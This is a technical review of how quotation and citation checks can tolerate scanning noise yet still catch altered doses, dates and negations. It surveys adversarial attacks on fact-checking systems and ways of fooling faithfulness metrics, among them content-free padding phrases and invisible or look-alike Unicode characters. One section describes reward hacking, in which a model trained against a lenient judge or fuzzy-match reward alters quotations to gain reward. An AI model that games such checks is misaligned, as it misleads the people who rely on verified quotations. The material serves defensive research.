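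Thorne and colleagues attacked six FEVER systems with altered claims. They wrote 61 rules for rewriting common kinds of sentence, 42 of which negated the claim. One rule turned the false claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" into a true one by adding "not". They also tried two automatic methods meant to reword claims without changing their meaning. They then checked whether about 100 claims from each method were grammatical and had the right label. They multiplied the share of valid claims by the average score the systems lost, and called the result potency.

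| Method | Average score lost (%) | Valid claims (%) | Potency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 63.2 | 89.5 | 56.5 |
| No alteration | 44.8 | 97.0 | 43.5 |
| Automatic rewording rules, best version | 57.8 | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| Synonyms and retranslation | 65.6 | 34.0 | 22.3 |

The attack that replaced words with synonyms and then translated the result into another language and back seemed to be the strongest, but a manual check found that two thirds of its claims were ungrammatical or wrongly labelled. Many of the systems' apparent errors were therefore not errors. Hand-written rules caused more real errors than either automatic method. An attack's success rate means little unless a person has confirmed how the edits affected the meaning.

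*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes how the organisers then turned the attacks into a competition. Some teams built systems, others wrote up to 1,000 claims to defeat them, and the builders could then repair their systems. The attackers could submit 50 claims twice a day and see how every system scored, which let them learn by trial and error.

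The system that scored highest on ordinary claims, at 68.5%, scored only 35.8% on the attacks. One team rewrote dates, for example changing "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005". On 94 of these claims, the eight systems chose the right label 34% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among three labels. The team that wrote the date attacks was the only one to submit a repaired system. It added rules for date arithmetic, but its score on the attacks rose only from 32.9% to 36.6%.

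The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares attacks that alter FEVER claims. The systems it lists as targets all date from 2020 or earlier, so the scores are of little use for predicting how a current model would do. The altered claims still need to be checked by hand.

### Nearly identical texts with different answers

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, give a definition that fits the adversary's problem closely. Around a text x, they consider every text x′ within some distance ε, together with its correct label y′:

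{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is a sample of these neighbours, usually chosen because their correct label differs from that of x. A fuzzy match labels every text within its tolerance "faithful". If d is edit distance and ε is the tolerance, the check therefore accepts every false quotation in the contrast set, however the designer tunes it. Gardner and colleagues relied on experts, rather than edit counts, to judge which texts were close.

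The experts made contrast sets for ten existing datasets, usually spending one to three minutes on each example. On DROP, a benchmark of questions about facts and numbers in a passage, a leading model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and it answered every question correctly in only 39% of the sets. On film reviews, where the task was to tell praise from criticism, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%. People tested on similar reviews scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions, so the edits had not simply made the task harder.

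The experts wrote their edits without looking at any model's answers, to avoid targeting one model's quirks. An adversary could target those quirks deliberately and probably do more damage. Gardner and colleagues also point out that a contrast set can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that there is none, because nobody can write out every nearby text. A check that catches all the altered doses in a test may still miss an altered unit.

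*Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay, 2021) takes such pairs from Wikipedia's revision history. Annotators read 304,671 revised sentences and judged that 107,056 of the revisions changed a fact. One revision raised the sales figure for the Toyota Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Other annotators wrote claims that one version supported and the other refuted, such as that Prius had sold more than 5 million. The resulting dataset, VitaminC, also draws on invented revisions and contains nearly 490,000 claim-evidence pairs.

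A model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of cases when the evidence changed. After training on VitaminC as well, it did so in 86%. Before that additional training, the model apparently often relied more on the claim or the general topic than on the evidence sentence.

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether edit distance could identify the revisions that changed a fact, assuming that larger edits were more likely to do so. This is close to a direct test of the idea behind a similarity threshold. Edit distance had a ROC AUC of 71%, compared with 92% for a trained model. Many revisions that left the facts unchanged were large. One editor replaced "stringent" with "drastic" and "seriousness" with "severity", and another swapped the order of recoveries and deaths in a sentence.

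### Changed numbers and negations in current models

*Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* provides the most useful recent test. It altered the numbers in true claims so that they contradicted the evidence. The table shows how many of the altered claims each model caught. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, a small, freely available model, before and after training it on altered claims.

| Alteration | GPT-5.4 Pro (%) | Qwen3-8B, untrained (%) | Trained on all six types (%) | Trained on the other five (%) |
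|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong range | 93.4 | 82.4 | 95.8 | 95.3 |
| "About" and a wrong number | 92.7 | 85.1 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
| Random digits | 90.1 | 87.0 | 99.5 | 94.0 |
| Wrong number in words | 86.1 | 69.6 | 96.3 | 62.0 |
| Added minus sign | 39.2 | 27.3 | 98.1 | 67.3 |
| Number hidden by # signs | 17.0 | 8.9 | 100.0 | 13.4 |

GPT-5.4 Pro caught 74.0% of altered claims on average, but two unusual types of alteration lower that figure. One hides the claim's number, which arguably makes the claim incomplete rather than false. The other adds a minus sign and was applied to only about 50 claims. The model caught between 86% and 93% of each of the other four types. It also rejected 22% of the unaltered true claims.

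The comparison with GPT-5 is more worrying. Aarnes and Setty had tested it on the same kinds of alteration to claims from the same dataset. It caught 89% of the random digits and 33% of the added minus signs, so the newer model was only slightly better. An accidental error rate of around 10% might be tolerable in some uses, but it gives an adversary many opportunities to get altered claims past the check.

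In *MedFabric*, Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) came closer to imitating an adversary. They had GPT-4o make small factual changes to 646 correct medical answers and kept only the altered answers that a language-model judge wrongly preferred to the correct ones. About 54% of the changes replaced a medical term or something similar, and 30% changed a number or a dose. Most of the rest were reversals, such as "with" for "without". The altered answers had a median overlap of 0.95 with the originals, measured by a version of ROUGE.

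Detectors based on embeddings scored between 41% and 48%, where guessing gives about 50%. A strong language model given the right source passage scored 91%. This figure is more relevant to faithfulness checks, which always have a source. An off-the-shelf entailment model given the right passage scored only 56.6%. Single-word reversals were the hardest changes to catch. Some of the remaining errors may lie in the dataset, because annotators confirmed only about 86% of a sample of the changes as factual errors.

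When the researchers supplied the wrong passage, the strong model relied on it and its score fell to about 35%, lower than with no passage. They recovered part of the loss by having the system decline to answer when the passage did not closely resemble the question, which raised one score from 61% to 74%. This should help when a search returns the wrong document, but it is unlikely to help against tampering, because a passage with one altered word resembles the question as closely as the original did.

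A detector built to look for negation may catch it more easily. *FACTWASH* (2026), a system for catching AI rewrites that turn hearsay into fact, detects negations with an F1 score of 0.91 in kinds of text it was not tuned for. But such a detector can be narrow. In the same project's tests, the system's main gate missed a change from "1.2 million dollars" to "1.2 million euros", although a separate comparison flagged it.

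### Does training help with new kinds of edit?

The best available evidence is in the last column of the table, which shows how the trained model did on a type of alteration left out of its training. Training on the other five types was enough for wrong ranges, approximate numbers and random digits, and it helped a good deal with minus signs. It hardly helped with hidden numbers, and on wrong numbers written out in words the trained model did worse than the untrained one.

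Training can therefore carry over to new edits, but it is hard to predict which ones. In hindsight, this makes some sense. A model that has learned to compare 12 with 47 can also compare 12 with "between 30 and 40", but nothing in those examples teaches it to read "fifty million" as 50,000,000.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned to compare amounts, and not just to recognise clumsy edits. Training improved its results most when the wrong number was close to the right one, by 7.5 percentage points when the two differed by less than 10% and by 2.9 points when they differed by more than 100%. A model that only recognised clumsy edits should have improved most on the obvious ones. The improvement also carried over to Spanish, although all the training claims were in English.

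The researchers then ran the reverse test, using 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which the claim stayed the same and a number in the evidence changed. The untrained model judged both versions correctly in 84.3% of pairs, compared with 54.5% for the model trained on altered claims. The trained model accepted evidence of "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that something had "grossed more than $25 million". It had apparently learned to check whether two numbers were roughly equal, which was enough to catch the altered claims in its training but doesn't work when the claim sets a limit.

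Training on VitaminC instead raised the figure to 96.6%, but that model did poorly on the altered claims. Training on both kinds of example worked best on both tests. This is encouraging for accidental errors, because a developer can collect the common types and train on all of them. It offers less protection against an adversary, who needs only one type of error that the developer left out, and the training itself may have made the model vulnerable to that type.

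### Raising the score with empty sentences

An adversary can also raise the score without changing the false statement. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this by adding phrases with no factual content to summaries. They arrived at one phrase, "the document discusses", by looking for word pairs that were unusually common in the fifth of summaries each metric scored highest. They also tried a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document.

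When submitted alone in place of a summary, these phrases scored over 0.2 higher on average than the real summaries on the trained metrics SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding the phrases to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the addition raised the AlignScore of a statement about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76. A check with a threshold of 0.5 would have gone from rejecting the statement to accepting it.

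The phrases barely affected the GPT-4o mini judge, but it was also the metric that sometimes relied on its own knowledge over the source. Replacing a trained metric with a judge therefore reduces one weakness but introduces another.

Ramprasad and Wallace argue that it is fair to expect sensible scores on such odd text, even if nobody trained these metrics on it, because developers offer the metrics for arbitrary summaries. The expectation is even more reasonable when someone is trying to deceive the check, since an adversary is free to write odd text.

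Fuzzy matching has a similar weakness, because surrounding a false statement with accurate quotations lengthens the text and so increases the number of edits allowed. The remedy for both kinds of check is to score each sentence separately and use the lowest score, so that an extra sentence cannot raise the result.

### When passing the check earns a reward

Developers increasingly train models with automatic rewards, and a citation check is an obvious candidate for such a reward. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight language-model judges that might provide it. They prepared a long report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims. One altered claim described the Taylor series, a standard tool of calculus, as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defines it as infinite. Each judge then decided whether the source supported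 the claim in each of 624 citations, only 18.4% of which were supported.

The best F1 score was 0.75, from Claude Opus 4.6. A judge with that score makes two mistakes for every three good citations it accepts. The differences between the judges' scores on this task were small enough to be due to chance, but some judges accepted more bad citations while others rejected more good ones. Leung and colleagues argue that this matters more for training than the overall score does, because a lenient judge rewards the model each time it accepts an unsupported claim.

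Their experiment compares judges but does not test what a model learns from them. They cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which rewards rose during training against weak judges, but stronger judges did not confirm the improvement. They also describe a 2022 system by Menick and colleagues whose reward came from a model's judgment of whether each quoted passage supported its claim. Both rewards depended on a model's judgment, so these studies are only indirect evidence about a reward based on fuzzy matching.

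Fuzzy matching can encourage a model to alter quotations if training also rewards quotations that support the model's claims. Fuzzy matching alone would not, since an accurate copy also earns the full reward. But if a guideline uses the words "may consider" and the model's claim uses "should", writing "should" inside the quotation marks would increase the reward for support and leave the reward for matching unchanged. A developer can remove this incentive by requiring an exact match during training, even if the finished system will have to tolerate bad scans.

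### Characters that nobody can see

Exact matching does not tolerate a changed digit, but someone can exploit its strictness. Some letters in different alphabets, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a", look the same on screen but have different Unicode numbers. Unicode also includes invisible characters. If a source contains either kind, an honest quotation typed from the page will fail an exact match, and the person who typed it will see no difference. The Unicode normalization forms do not solve this, because they keep the two alphabets distinct and leave many invisible characters in place.

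These characters often get into documents innocently, through web pages and word processors, but someone could also insert them deliberately to make a document hard to check. The direct damage is limited to false rejects. However, an operator who receives many complaints about correct quotations being rejected may decide the check is too strict and replace it with a 95% threshold. That threshold would probably apply to every document in the system, so altered doses and dates could then pass in any of them.

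A better response is for the program to remove invisible characters from both texts, convert look-alike letters to a single form before comparing the texts, and warn the operator when a word mixes two alphabets. None of these steps allows a digit to differ between the texts. Some languages need certain invisible characters for correct spelling, so the list of characters to remove should depend on the language of the source.

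## How can a check tolerate noise and still catch a changed number?

The simplest way to stop a model from changing a digit in a quotation is to have software copy the text. In this design, called copying by pointer, the model gives only the number or position of a passage, and a program inserts the stored words. The program needs no similarity threshold because the model writes no quotation to compare.

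### Copying by pointer

Yeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a basic version for medical documents:

1. A program divides the documents into passages of about a paragraph and gives each a unique label.
2. It shows the model the passages most relevant to a question, along with their labels.
3. The model writes an answer that includes the labels of the passages it wants to quote.
4. The program looks up each label and inserts the stored passage in a blue box, discarding any version the model wrote. If no passage has that label, the quotation is invalid.

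Yeung, who works at the medical device design company Invetech, tried the method on 60 cases. None of the boxes contained altered text, which the design ensures if the program works. The share of cases with invented details elsewhere in the answer fell from 12% to 2%, or from about seven cases to one. The share of relevant quotations rose from 90% to 92%, a difference of one case. The test is too small to show much more than that the method did no obvious harm.

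In a blog post about the method, also called *Deterministic Quoting*, Willison (2024) points out that the model may still choose misleading quotations. Suppose the sentence after the committee's refusal is "It reversed this decision in May." A model could point to the refusal alone, which would mislead readers even though every word in the box was genuine. Pointing to whole sentences at least rules out quotations such as "The committee did ... approve the 1.5 mg dose".

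Some companies now offer copying by pointer as a ready-made feature. Anthropic's *Citations* documents one such feature, which splits documents into sentences and returns each cited passage with its position. In an earlier version of the documentation, Anthropic said that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers", but this guarantee does not cover what the model writes beside them. In the documentation's example, the model extracts the colour of grass by writing "green" itself and citing the sentence "The grass is green." A model extracting a dose could likewise write "15 mg" and cite the committee's sentence, which has 1.5 mg. The feature also cannot cite scans that contain no extractable text.

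The best test of how well models choose passages comes from British hospitals. For *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) numbered the lines of clinical guidelines and had the same models answer questions in two ways, by listing line numbers and by copying the relevant sentences word for word. The table gives the results for one model, gpt-oss-120b, on 96 questions about acute care.

| Method | Share of the reference answer recovered (%) | Share of the output found in the reference answer (%) | Average length (words) |
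|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the sentences | 82.8 | 78.8 | 45 |
| Listing line numbers | 94.1 | 53.8 | 109 |

Ive and colleagues call line numbers the strongest method, but the answers built from them recovered more partly because they were more than twice as long. The extra length may be worthwhile for hospital use. Clinicians found no major omissions in these answers and major additions in 6.2%, whereas 16.7% of answers had major omissions when the instructions were to copy only the smallest safe set of sentences. Neither the clinicians' ratings nor the scores in the table show how often a model altered a word while copying, because the clinicians did not rate the ordinary copies and the scores measure overlap with a reference answer.

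Choosing passages is harder in research papers. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system whose answers consist entirely of text from papers on language technology. On 100 pairs of queries and passages, the best model's choice of words scored an F1 of 53.6 out of 100 against human annotators' choices, and the best general language model scored 48.7. The annotators found the task subjective, so a perfect score may be unrealistic, but many of the differences were probably real mistakes. A reader who sees only verified quotations cannot notice a better passage that the model left out.

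### When the model writes the quotation itself

A system can also let the model write the quotation but restrict its choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With constrained decoding, a program removes every possible next token that would not continue an exact passage of the source. If the model has written "The committee did" and the source only ever follows those words with "not", the next word has to be "not".

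DeepMind used this method in GopherCite, an early system for answering questions with quoted evidence. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) found in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* that, after brief training, the model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time even without the restriction. The restriction removed the remaining copying errors, but they also found that the models could select misleading evidence from authoritative sources.

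In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) compared constrained decoding with a fuzzy repair. In the repair, the model writes its quotation freely, then a program finds the most similar passage in the cited document and substitutes the source's words if the similarity is at least 0.7. Similarity is the number of distinct words the two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in both together. The committee's sentence scores 11/12, or 0.92, without "not", and 11/13, or 0.85, with the wrong dose, so the program would replace both versions with the correct sentence. A tolerant threshold is safe here because the reader never sees the model's version.

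The table shows how well the quotations matched the correct evidence, as an F1 score out of 100.

| Question set | Model | Instructions only | Constrained decoding | Fuzzy repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (ASQA) | Qwen3-8B | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| General knowledge (ASQA) | Gemma 3 12B | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Gemma 3 12B | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |
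| Expert questions (ExpertQA) | Qwen3-8B | 5.6 | 27.2 | 28.4 |
| Expert questions (ExpertQA) | Gemma 3 12B | 16.0 | 27.3 | 30.1 |

Constrained quotations are always exact, so their low scores must come mostly from missing or badly chosen evidence. On the biomedical questions, 81.8% of citations were to the first two of the five documents supplied. The restriction can also prevent the model from answering. On the general knowledge questions, about 40% of attempts still failed after all the retries.

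Longer passages are harder to copy. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models on reproducing passages from contracts, scientific papers, computer code and random keys. On average, 51.9% of the outputs were exactly right. Some contained a plausible wrong character, such as "Ipv" for "IPv" in the middle of a key, and others stopped too early or too late. The paper introduces CopyGen, a small added network that proposes a stretch of source text and keeps only the part it predicts is safe. This raised the average to 70.3%. Unlike a pointer, CopyGen makes an exact copy more likely but does not guarantee one. A simpler rule that allowed only continuations of the source averaged 51.6%, no better than having no rule, because it did not determine where the requested passage should begin and end.

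Models given the same instruction differ widely in how often they quote word for word. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), about a system that drafts education plans, checked quotations from parents in ten interviews. The share found word for word was 95.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 40.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 25.0% for the system's base model. Fine-tuning raised the base model's share to 81.0%. Some of the models that were not fine-tuned may not have understood that the quotations had to be exact.

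Quote-Tuning, by contrast, trains a model to quote from memory rather than from a supplied document. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025) had a model write several responses to each prompt and measured the share of each response's 25-character sequences that appear verbatim in Wikipedia. They then trained the model to prefer the responses with higher shares. The share rose from 25.7% to 59.2% for Llama 2 7B continuing a piece of text, and from 34.9% to 54.5% for the chat version answering questions.

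These figures show that the model quoted more, but not that it quoted accurately. If Wikipedia contained the committee's sentence, the version dated 2021 would still score 95%, because only two of its 39 sequences include the wrong digit. The measure also treats many short matches like a few long ones, as the researchers acknowledge. Quote-Tuning reduces how much text a person has to check, but they still have to check the unmatched parts.

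### Align the texts and inspect the differences

None of these methods helps with a text that somebody has already written, such as a legal brief or Rosenbaum's book. A check can still tolerate bad scans if it looks at each difference separately. It needs a list of protected tokens (words or numbers such as doses, dates and negations) that it compares strictly while tolerating other differences.

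1. Find the most similar passage with a fuzzy match, as McCammon did for speeches, and extend it to whole sentences.
2. Normalize both texts, but keep decimal points, minus signs and superscripts. Rejoin words hyphenated at a line break.
3. Align the texts word by word, treating a number such as 1.5 as one word. The table used to calculate edit distance also gives the alignment, if the program traces the cheapest path back from the last cell.
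4. List every difference, including words that an ellipsis skips and words of the source sentence that lie just outside the quotation.
5. Convert protected tokens to a standard form, so that "12 March 2024" and "March 12, 2024" both become 2024-03-12, and compare them strictly.
6. Tolerate the other differences up to a limit, such as 5% of the characters.

The check uses the fuzzy score to find the passage, but not to judge whether the numbers are right. The table shows the procedure applied to the committee's sentence, assuming that any readable number in the stored source is correct.

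| Quotation or source | Difference found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "not " dropped | "not" is only in the source | Reject |
| 1.5 becomes 15 | 1.5 against 15 | Reject |
| 2024 becomes 2021 | 2024-03-12 against 2021-03-12 | Reject |
| "committee" scanned as "cornmittee" | One unprotected word | Accept |
| "approve" hyphenated at a line break | None after rejoining | Accept |
| "did ... approve" | The ellipsis skips "not" | Reject |
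| "5 mg dose" | 5 against 1.5 | Reject |
| Quotation begins just after "not" | "not" lies just outside it | Ask a person |
| 1.5 scanned as "1.S" | 1.5 against an unreadable number | Look at the page image |

A quotation that begins right after "not" in the source needs human review because it may still represent the source fairly. For example, a writer could fairly say that the committee refused to "approve the 1.5 mg dose on 12 March 2024".

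Comparing texts cannot settle the case in the last row, because the scan has damaged the digit and the source may have had 1.5, 1.8 or something else. The problem is worse when the scanner produces a legible but wrong digit. If the stored copy has 2021 and the quotation has 2024, either could be wrong, and only the page image can show which.

Such cases are common enough to matter. Suppose again that the source has a character error rate of 2%, that half of all misread digits turn into other digits, and that 20 of 1,000 quotations contain a changed digit. If each quotation contains the committee's sentence, with its eight digits, about 76 of the 980 unaltered quotations will disagree with the stored copy about a digit, so only about one disagreement in five is a real alteration. Automatically rejecting every disagreement would mostly reject accurate quotations, while accepting every one would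 let the changed numbers through.

The procedure still greatly reduces reviewers' work. The committee's sentence has 19 protected characters, in "not", the dose, its unit and the date. If these are the only protected characters in a 200-character quotation, a 2% error rate damages at least one of them 32% of the time. Reviewers would have to check about 330 of the 1,000 quotations, including nearly all 20 altered ones. With two similarity thresholds, they would have to check about 900. If the program accepted obvious damage to words, such as "nct" for "not", and referred only damaged digits and decimal points, reviewers would have to check about 180. At a 0.5% error rate, even the stricter version would refer only about 110.

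### How well do coded rules work?

*Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) tests a program that does part of this. The program extracts numbers, dates and names from a text and checks whether each survives in a rewrite. It compares numbers by value, so $1.9 billion matches 1,900 million. On 40 pairs of texts, all 33 of the changes it reported were real, and it found 35 of 37. But the AI assistant that wrote the program also labelled those pairs, and nobody checked the labels by hand. A different AI system audited 20 pairs and agreed with 26 of the 31 reported changes.

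Two of the five disputed changes were exact conversions, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years", which the program counts as errors and the auditor did not. Both positions are reasonable, because converting a unit is acceptable in a paraphrase but not in a quotation. The program looks for each value anywhere in the rewrite, so it would presumably miss two numbers that had swapped places, a problem that aligning the texts first avoids.

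Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, compared coded rules with trained models on 1,500 pairs of scientific sentences and summaries. Each system classified each summary as correct or as containing one of four kinds of error. The scores are F1, from 0 to 1, and the average covers all five answers.

| System | Average | Wrong unit | Wrong order of magnitude | Wrong relation |
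|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded rules | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Small model trained for the task | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The rules did worst on relations, such as "higher" becoming "lower", where they depend on handmade word lists. They should do better on quotations, which are much easier to align than the paraphrased summaries tested here. Still, the result suggests that a list can leave out a lot. A list for English might start with "not", "no" and "never", but it also needs "without", "unless", "except" and "failed to", as well as changes like "may" to "should". It also needs some medical terms, such as "hypotension" and "hypertension".

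The small trained model had the opposite weakness. Its accuracy on correct summaries fell from 96.7% to 36.5% when Zhang converted their units, for example from 95 °C to 368.15 K. Training on converted examples raised this to 98.2%. A coded rule can convert units using a table, but it needs some tolerance for rounding. Zhang's rules allow a 1% difference, which would make 2021 and 2024 equal if applied to years.

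*VERITYGATE* (2026), a system that checks summaries of structured data, requires each number to match a standard string exactly, which is safe but rejects "1.50" if the standard string is "1.5". In *DailyReport* (2026), a test of search systems, the judge's instructions allow rounding when two numbers have different numbers of digits, such as 100.1 and 100. Read literally, they also allow a 1.5 mg dose to become 2 mg. *Pix2Fact* (2026), a test with questions about photographs, has a better rule for doses. Its judge may accept only listed kinds of difference, and values must be exactly equal after conversion.

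Protected tokens also have to fit the language. Turkish usually marks negation inside the verb, so "onayladı" means "approved" and "onaylamadı" means "did not approve". A list of negative words would miss this difference, so the program would have to analyse the verb. Number formats also vary. In German, "1,5" is one and a half and "1.500" is fifteen hundred, so converting numbers to a standard form without accounting for the language can change their values, which is the kind of error the check is supposed to catch.

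None of these experiments tested the whole procedure on quotations from scanned documents, so the workload figures above remain estimates.

### Charging more for digits

The last step of the procedure still tolerates a few changes to unprotected words, whether they come from a scanner or a writer. A weighted edit distance can partly distinguish the two by giving likely scanning errors a lower weight than other changes. It is calculated like Levenshtein distance, except that each edit has its own weight instead of counting as 1.

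Common confusions that involve more than one character need an extra option in the formula for D(i, j). For "m" scanned as "rn", that option is D(i − 1, j − 2) plus a small penalty. Negation also needs its own rule, because the program should treat "not" as one unit instead of three letters with small penalties.

Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for reading "m" as "rn", 0.1 for a hyphen and line break together, and 1 for changing an ordinary letter. The penalty for changing a digit, a decimal point or a whole negation is 10.

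| Change | Ordinary distance | Weighted distance |
|---|---|---|
| "not " dropped | 4 | 10 |
| 1.5 becomes 15 | 1 | 10 |
| 2024 becomes 2021 | 1 | 10 |
| "committee" scanned as "cornmittee" | 2 | 0.2 |
| "approve" hyphenated at a line break | 2 | 0.1 |

Any limit between 0.2 and 10 now separates the harmless changes from the harmful ones. But these weights are made up to suit the example, so the table shows how the method works without measuring its accuracy on real scans.

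A developer with corrected transcripts could instead calculate the weights from how often each misreading occurs. The weight is usually the negative logarithm of the misreading's probability, so common errors get low weights. If the scanner often reads 3 as 8, that error gets a low weight even though it can change a dose. A single weight cannot express both how likely an error is and how much harm it does, so digits are better left to the strict comparison, with the page image used to settle disagreements.

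Dividing the total penalty by the length of the text would also let a changed number pass in a long quotation again. In a 200-character quotation, a changed digit with a penalty of 10 gives a similarity of 1 − 10/200, or 0.95, which just passes a 95% threshold. Limiting the penalty within each word works better. With a limit of 0.5, "cornmittee" passes for "committee" but "billion" fails for "million", even if nobody specifically protected those words.

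The weights help less when a vision-language model has replaced "committee" with "commission". A writer might have made the same change, so the check has to pass it to a judge.

### Judges and people for the remaining cases

By this stage, a language-model judge can be given a narrow question, such as whether replacing "committee" with "commission" changes the meaning of a sentence. That should be easier than searching a whole passage for an unknown error. The experiments described earlier mostly tested judges on the broader task, so their error rates may not apply here.

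The closest test of a complete pipeline used references instead of quotations. In *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, a short paper at the AI conference AAAI, Misra and Udandarao (2026) checked about 200 references written by three language models. Their program first searches scholarly databases for the exact title and first author. If that fails, it uses fuzzy search to find similar publications, and a small language model, Llama 3 8B, compares the reference with them.

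Exact lookup found about 65% of the invented references, and fuzzy search raised this to about 75%. At the rates of invention the researchers report, the set contained only about 33 invented references, so fuzzy search found about three more. For the full pipeline, they report a precision of about 80%, so roughly one in five flagged references was not invented. They do not report what share of the invented references it found, so it is unclear how much the language model added.

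Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a newer tool for lawyers that combines coded rules with model calls to check that a cited case exists and supports the document's argument. Its developers tested it on 26 court filings with false citations, but the announcement gives no error rates. The tool takes about eight minutes per document. The underlying software prompts the model again until its output satisfies the rules. This works well for fixing badly formatted answers, but if a rule is too lenient, repeated attempts give a wrong answer more chances to pass.

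A safer design lets the model interpret the text but not overrule the strict comparison. In the system described in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), one model proposes a finding with quotations, and another reads them and gives its own verdict. Code drops any quotation that does not appear in the source as one unbroken passage. It accepts the finding only if at least one quotation remains and the two models agree. A numerical comparison must list each quoted value, the period it covers, and any conversion factor, so that a program or a person can redo the arithmetic.

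Reviewers also need to know what the earlier stages checked. In *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), which extracts records from reports of meetings, a model keeps, fixes or drops each link between documents and gives a reason. The project saves the dropped links in a separate table so that somebody can review them later. But the quotation check for the published data covers only the first 120 characters of each segment. The project discloses this limit; otherwise, a user might trust an unchecked date near the end of a long quotation.

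A judge given only text cannot recover a damaged digit. It can guess the most likely dose, but the source may report an unusual one. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool for a historical archive that handles a similar uncertainty well. When the tool can only estimate which page a word is on, it labels the page number as an estimate, links to the image and instructs the AI system to read the scan before citing the page. A quotation check could do the same for a doubtful digit, preferably with a person reading the image, since vision-language models sometimes guess too.

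If the image is missing or illegible, the check has to leave the number unverified. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) proposes a suitable default, marking a number as verified only after it passes a strict comparison with an authoritative source. A damaged 1.5 would then appear without the mark, even if the rest of the quotation matched perfectly.
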